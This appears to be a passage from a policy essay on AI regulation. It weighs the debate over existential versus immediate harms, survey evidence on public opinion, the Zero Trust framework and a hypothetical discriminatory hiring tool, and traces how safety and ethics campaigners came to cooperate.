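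The best direct test is of public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reported three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses so that they could not choose convenient ones afterwards.

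Participants each saw five headlines with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI, except for a control group that saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

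Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, the rating of AI's capability to cause such harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second, as the critics would predict, participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Every group in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

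The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make the public forget about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about governments. A survey participant can give every risk the highest rating, but a minister has limited time, and work on biological weapons leaves less of it for welfare software. The experiments did not test legislators, budgets, newspaper editors or years of repeated coverage, which were mostly what the critics were complaining about.

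Campaigners have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that campaigns centred on extinction have failed to mobilise people for long.

### What frontier rules leave out

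The claim that frontier rules would leave existing harms untouched is largely correct. The white paper's definition excludes narrow systems, so it would not cover the facial recognition program behind a wrongful arrest. Even a frontier model can do great damage without posing a severe risk. Human Rights Watch's *The Human Cost of Unregulated AI Tools* (2026) describes nine days in which xAI's chatbot Grok generated about 4.4 million images on the social network X, nearly half of them containing sexualised imagery of women. Some showed real people, whom users had "undressed" without their consent. This harm is not catastrophic under California's SB 53, which sets the threshold at mass death or billion-dollar damage.

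Anderljung and colleagues conceded that there were "many risks and harms that this proposal will not address", and wanted frontier rules to "complement and bolster" urgent action on current systems. The safety practices they proposed could also help with lesser harms. For example, a pre-release test of whether Grok would undress a stranger in an image on request would have been quick and cheap.

So the gap is a reason to pass other laws as well, and it is an objection to frontier rules only if a legislature passes them and then stops. Kolt (2024), a co-author of the white paper, argued that policymakers are responsible for both kinds of risk, and cited COVID-19 as an example of the harm that neglecting rare disasters can cause.

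Some critics wanted to put present harms first as preparation for future ones. Groups attending the Bletchley summit argued in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) that society would be unprepared for future problems without the institutions and powers to handle current ones. Lawfare made a similar case, pointing out that legislators can amend an existing AI law more easily than they can write a new one. This argument is persuasive about inspectors, courts and penalties, but less so about expertise, because an office that has spent five years auditing loan software still won't know how to test whether a model gives help with pathogens.

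### The alternatives as regulatory designs

On 10 August 2023, Accountable Tech published the most complete alternative, the *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework*, written with AI Now and the privacy group EPIC. The name comes from computer security, where "zero trust" means that a network checks every user. The framework has three principles.

The framework's first demand was to enforce existing law, including statutes on civil rights, fair housing, credit, consumer protection and competition. The Federal Trade Commission had already forced companies to delete algorithms trained on improperly obtained data. The framework also called for clarifying that Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect the makers of generative AI. Enforcement can begin without waiting for Congress, but it depends on the administration's willingness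 to act.

The framework also proposed outright bans on predictive policing, social scoring, emotion recognition, facial recognition in public spaces and fully automated hiring or firing. Companies could collect sensitive data only where a service strictly needed it. The dominant cloud providers, which the framework named as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, could not own or hold a stake in large commercial AI businesses. On a plain reading, this would have forced Microsoft to give up its interest in OpenAI, which would have hurt the industry far more than any licence fee. The EU has since banned several of these practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, with some exceptions.

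The third principle puts the burden of proof on companies. A company would have to show that a large model or automated decision system works as advertised and is not harmful before releasing it. After release, outside auditors with full access would check its effects on civil rights and privacy every year. The framework used drug approval as a guide, noting that only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reaches the market, but it did not call for an "FDA for AI".

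This would be close to licensing for a much wider range of products than the white paper covered, so Carpenter and Ezell's objections to drug-style approval apply at least as strongly. The framework also accused industry leaders of delaying action by asking for a new agency, but it did not explain which existing regulator could examine thousands of products before release.

The framework adopted as a minimum the five protections in the White House's October 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative. The Blueprint had no legal force, but it was useful as a checklist that legislators could turn into legal duties.

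### A hiring tool built on a large model

An example helps show how these approaches differ. Suppose a software company adapts another firm's large language model to read job applications and rank the applicants. The tool receives no information about race, but it has learned to mark people down for certain postcodes and for gaps in employment. A witness before the Canadian parliament warned that such details can stand in for a legally protected characteristic (openparliament.ca). Suppose the tool shortlists 300 of 1,000 white applicants and 180 of 1,000 equally qualified Black applicants. The second rate is 60% of the first, and American regulators have long treated anything below 80% as a warning sign.

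| Approach | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The white paper's frontier rules | A dangerous ability in the underlying model, such as hacking | The biased ranking, and everything if the model is below the threshold |
| Existing discrimination law | The unequal result, if someone finds it and sues | Applicants who never learn that software rejected them |
| The Blueprint's protections, made binding | Secret use of the tool, and rejections with no explanation or appeal | A human reviewer who always agrees with the ranking |
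| A ban on fully automated hiring | Rejection with no human involved | The same ranking, if a recruiter clicks "approve" |
| Proof before sale, with outside audits | The 60% ratio, before any employer buys the tool | Bias that appears after an update, or against a group nobody tested |
| Liability | The cost to victims who can prove their case | Small losses spread over many people, and disputes about who is responsible |

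Testing before sale can reveal a disparity that a single employer could miss, an advantage the table does not show. An employer with 50 applicants from each group would shortlist about 15 white applicants and nine Black ones, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The tool's maker can test it on thousands of applications and see the pattern clearly. This is a good reason to place some duties on the maker as well as the employer.

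Enforcement is weaker than it looked in 2023. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases in which an apparently neutral practice disadvantages one group, as this tool does. Applicants can still sue, but the Center for American Progress noted that courts had yet to decide whether the developer, the company using the system or both would be liable. Courts have since begun to address the question. In July 2024 a federal judge let a rejected applicant continue suing Workday, which sells hiring software, as an agent of the employers that used it.

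No single approach is enough here, and the white paper's is the least useful. For a model that can break into computer networks, the ranking is nearly reversed. A ban on automated hiring would not apply, a lawsuit would come too late, and the Zero Trust framework has no rules against the theft of a model's weights.

### Where the two sides agreed

Both sides wanted companies to bear the burden of proving their products safe. Gebru and colleagues put that burden on whoever builds or deploys a generative system. Under the pause letter they criticized, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), developers would need well-justified confidence in a system's effects, and more confidence as the possible effects grew. The white paper's licensing option also put the burden on developers. The two sides disagreed over what companies should have to prove and for which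 products.

The two camps also agreed on outside scrutiny. Anderljung and colleagues thought third-party audits would be useful for AI models in general, and the Bletchley communiqué of November 2023 called for independent testing at every stage of development and use. One of the communiqué's signatories, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, employed Jess Whittlestone, a lead author of the white paper, so the camps overlapped more than their arguments suggested.

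By 2026 many campaigners were working together. The AFL-CIO's technology institute, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March. The AFL-CIO had signed the letter against the Bletchley agenda, so organisations from opposite sides of the 2023 dispute now support the same text. According to Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, which reproduces part of the declaration, it would prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. The declaration also opposes concentrated power.

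The alliance has spread into electoral politics. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) reported plans for a joint event in September with Bernie Sanders, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported that the group Guardrails Action warned candidates in October that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation.

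Researchers have moved less than campaigners. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that work on safety and work on ethics had developed in relative isolation, and Bareis and colleagues still consider talk of existential risk harmful to regulation. Campaigners can cooperate without settling that argument, since a union may oppose machines that replace its members without expecting those machines to kill anyone. The old dispute over scope also remains unresolved in the declaration. Its demand for review before development covers highly autonomous systems that people may not be able to control, but not programs that rank job applications.
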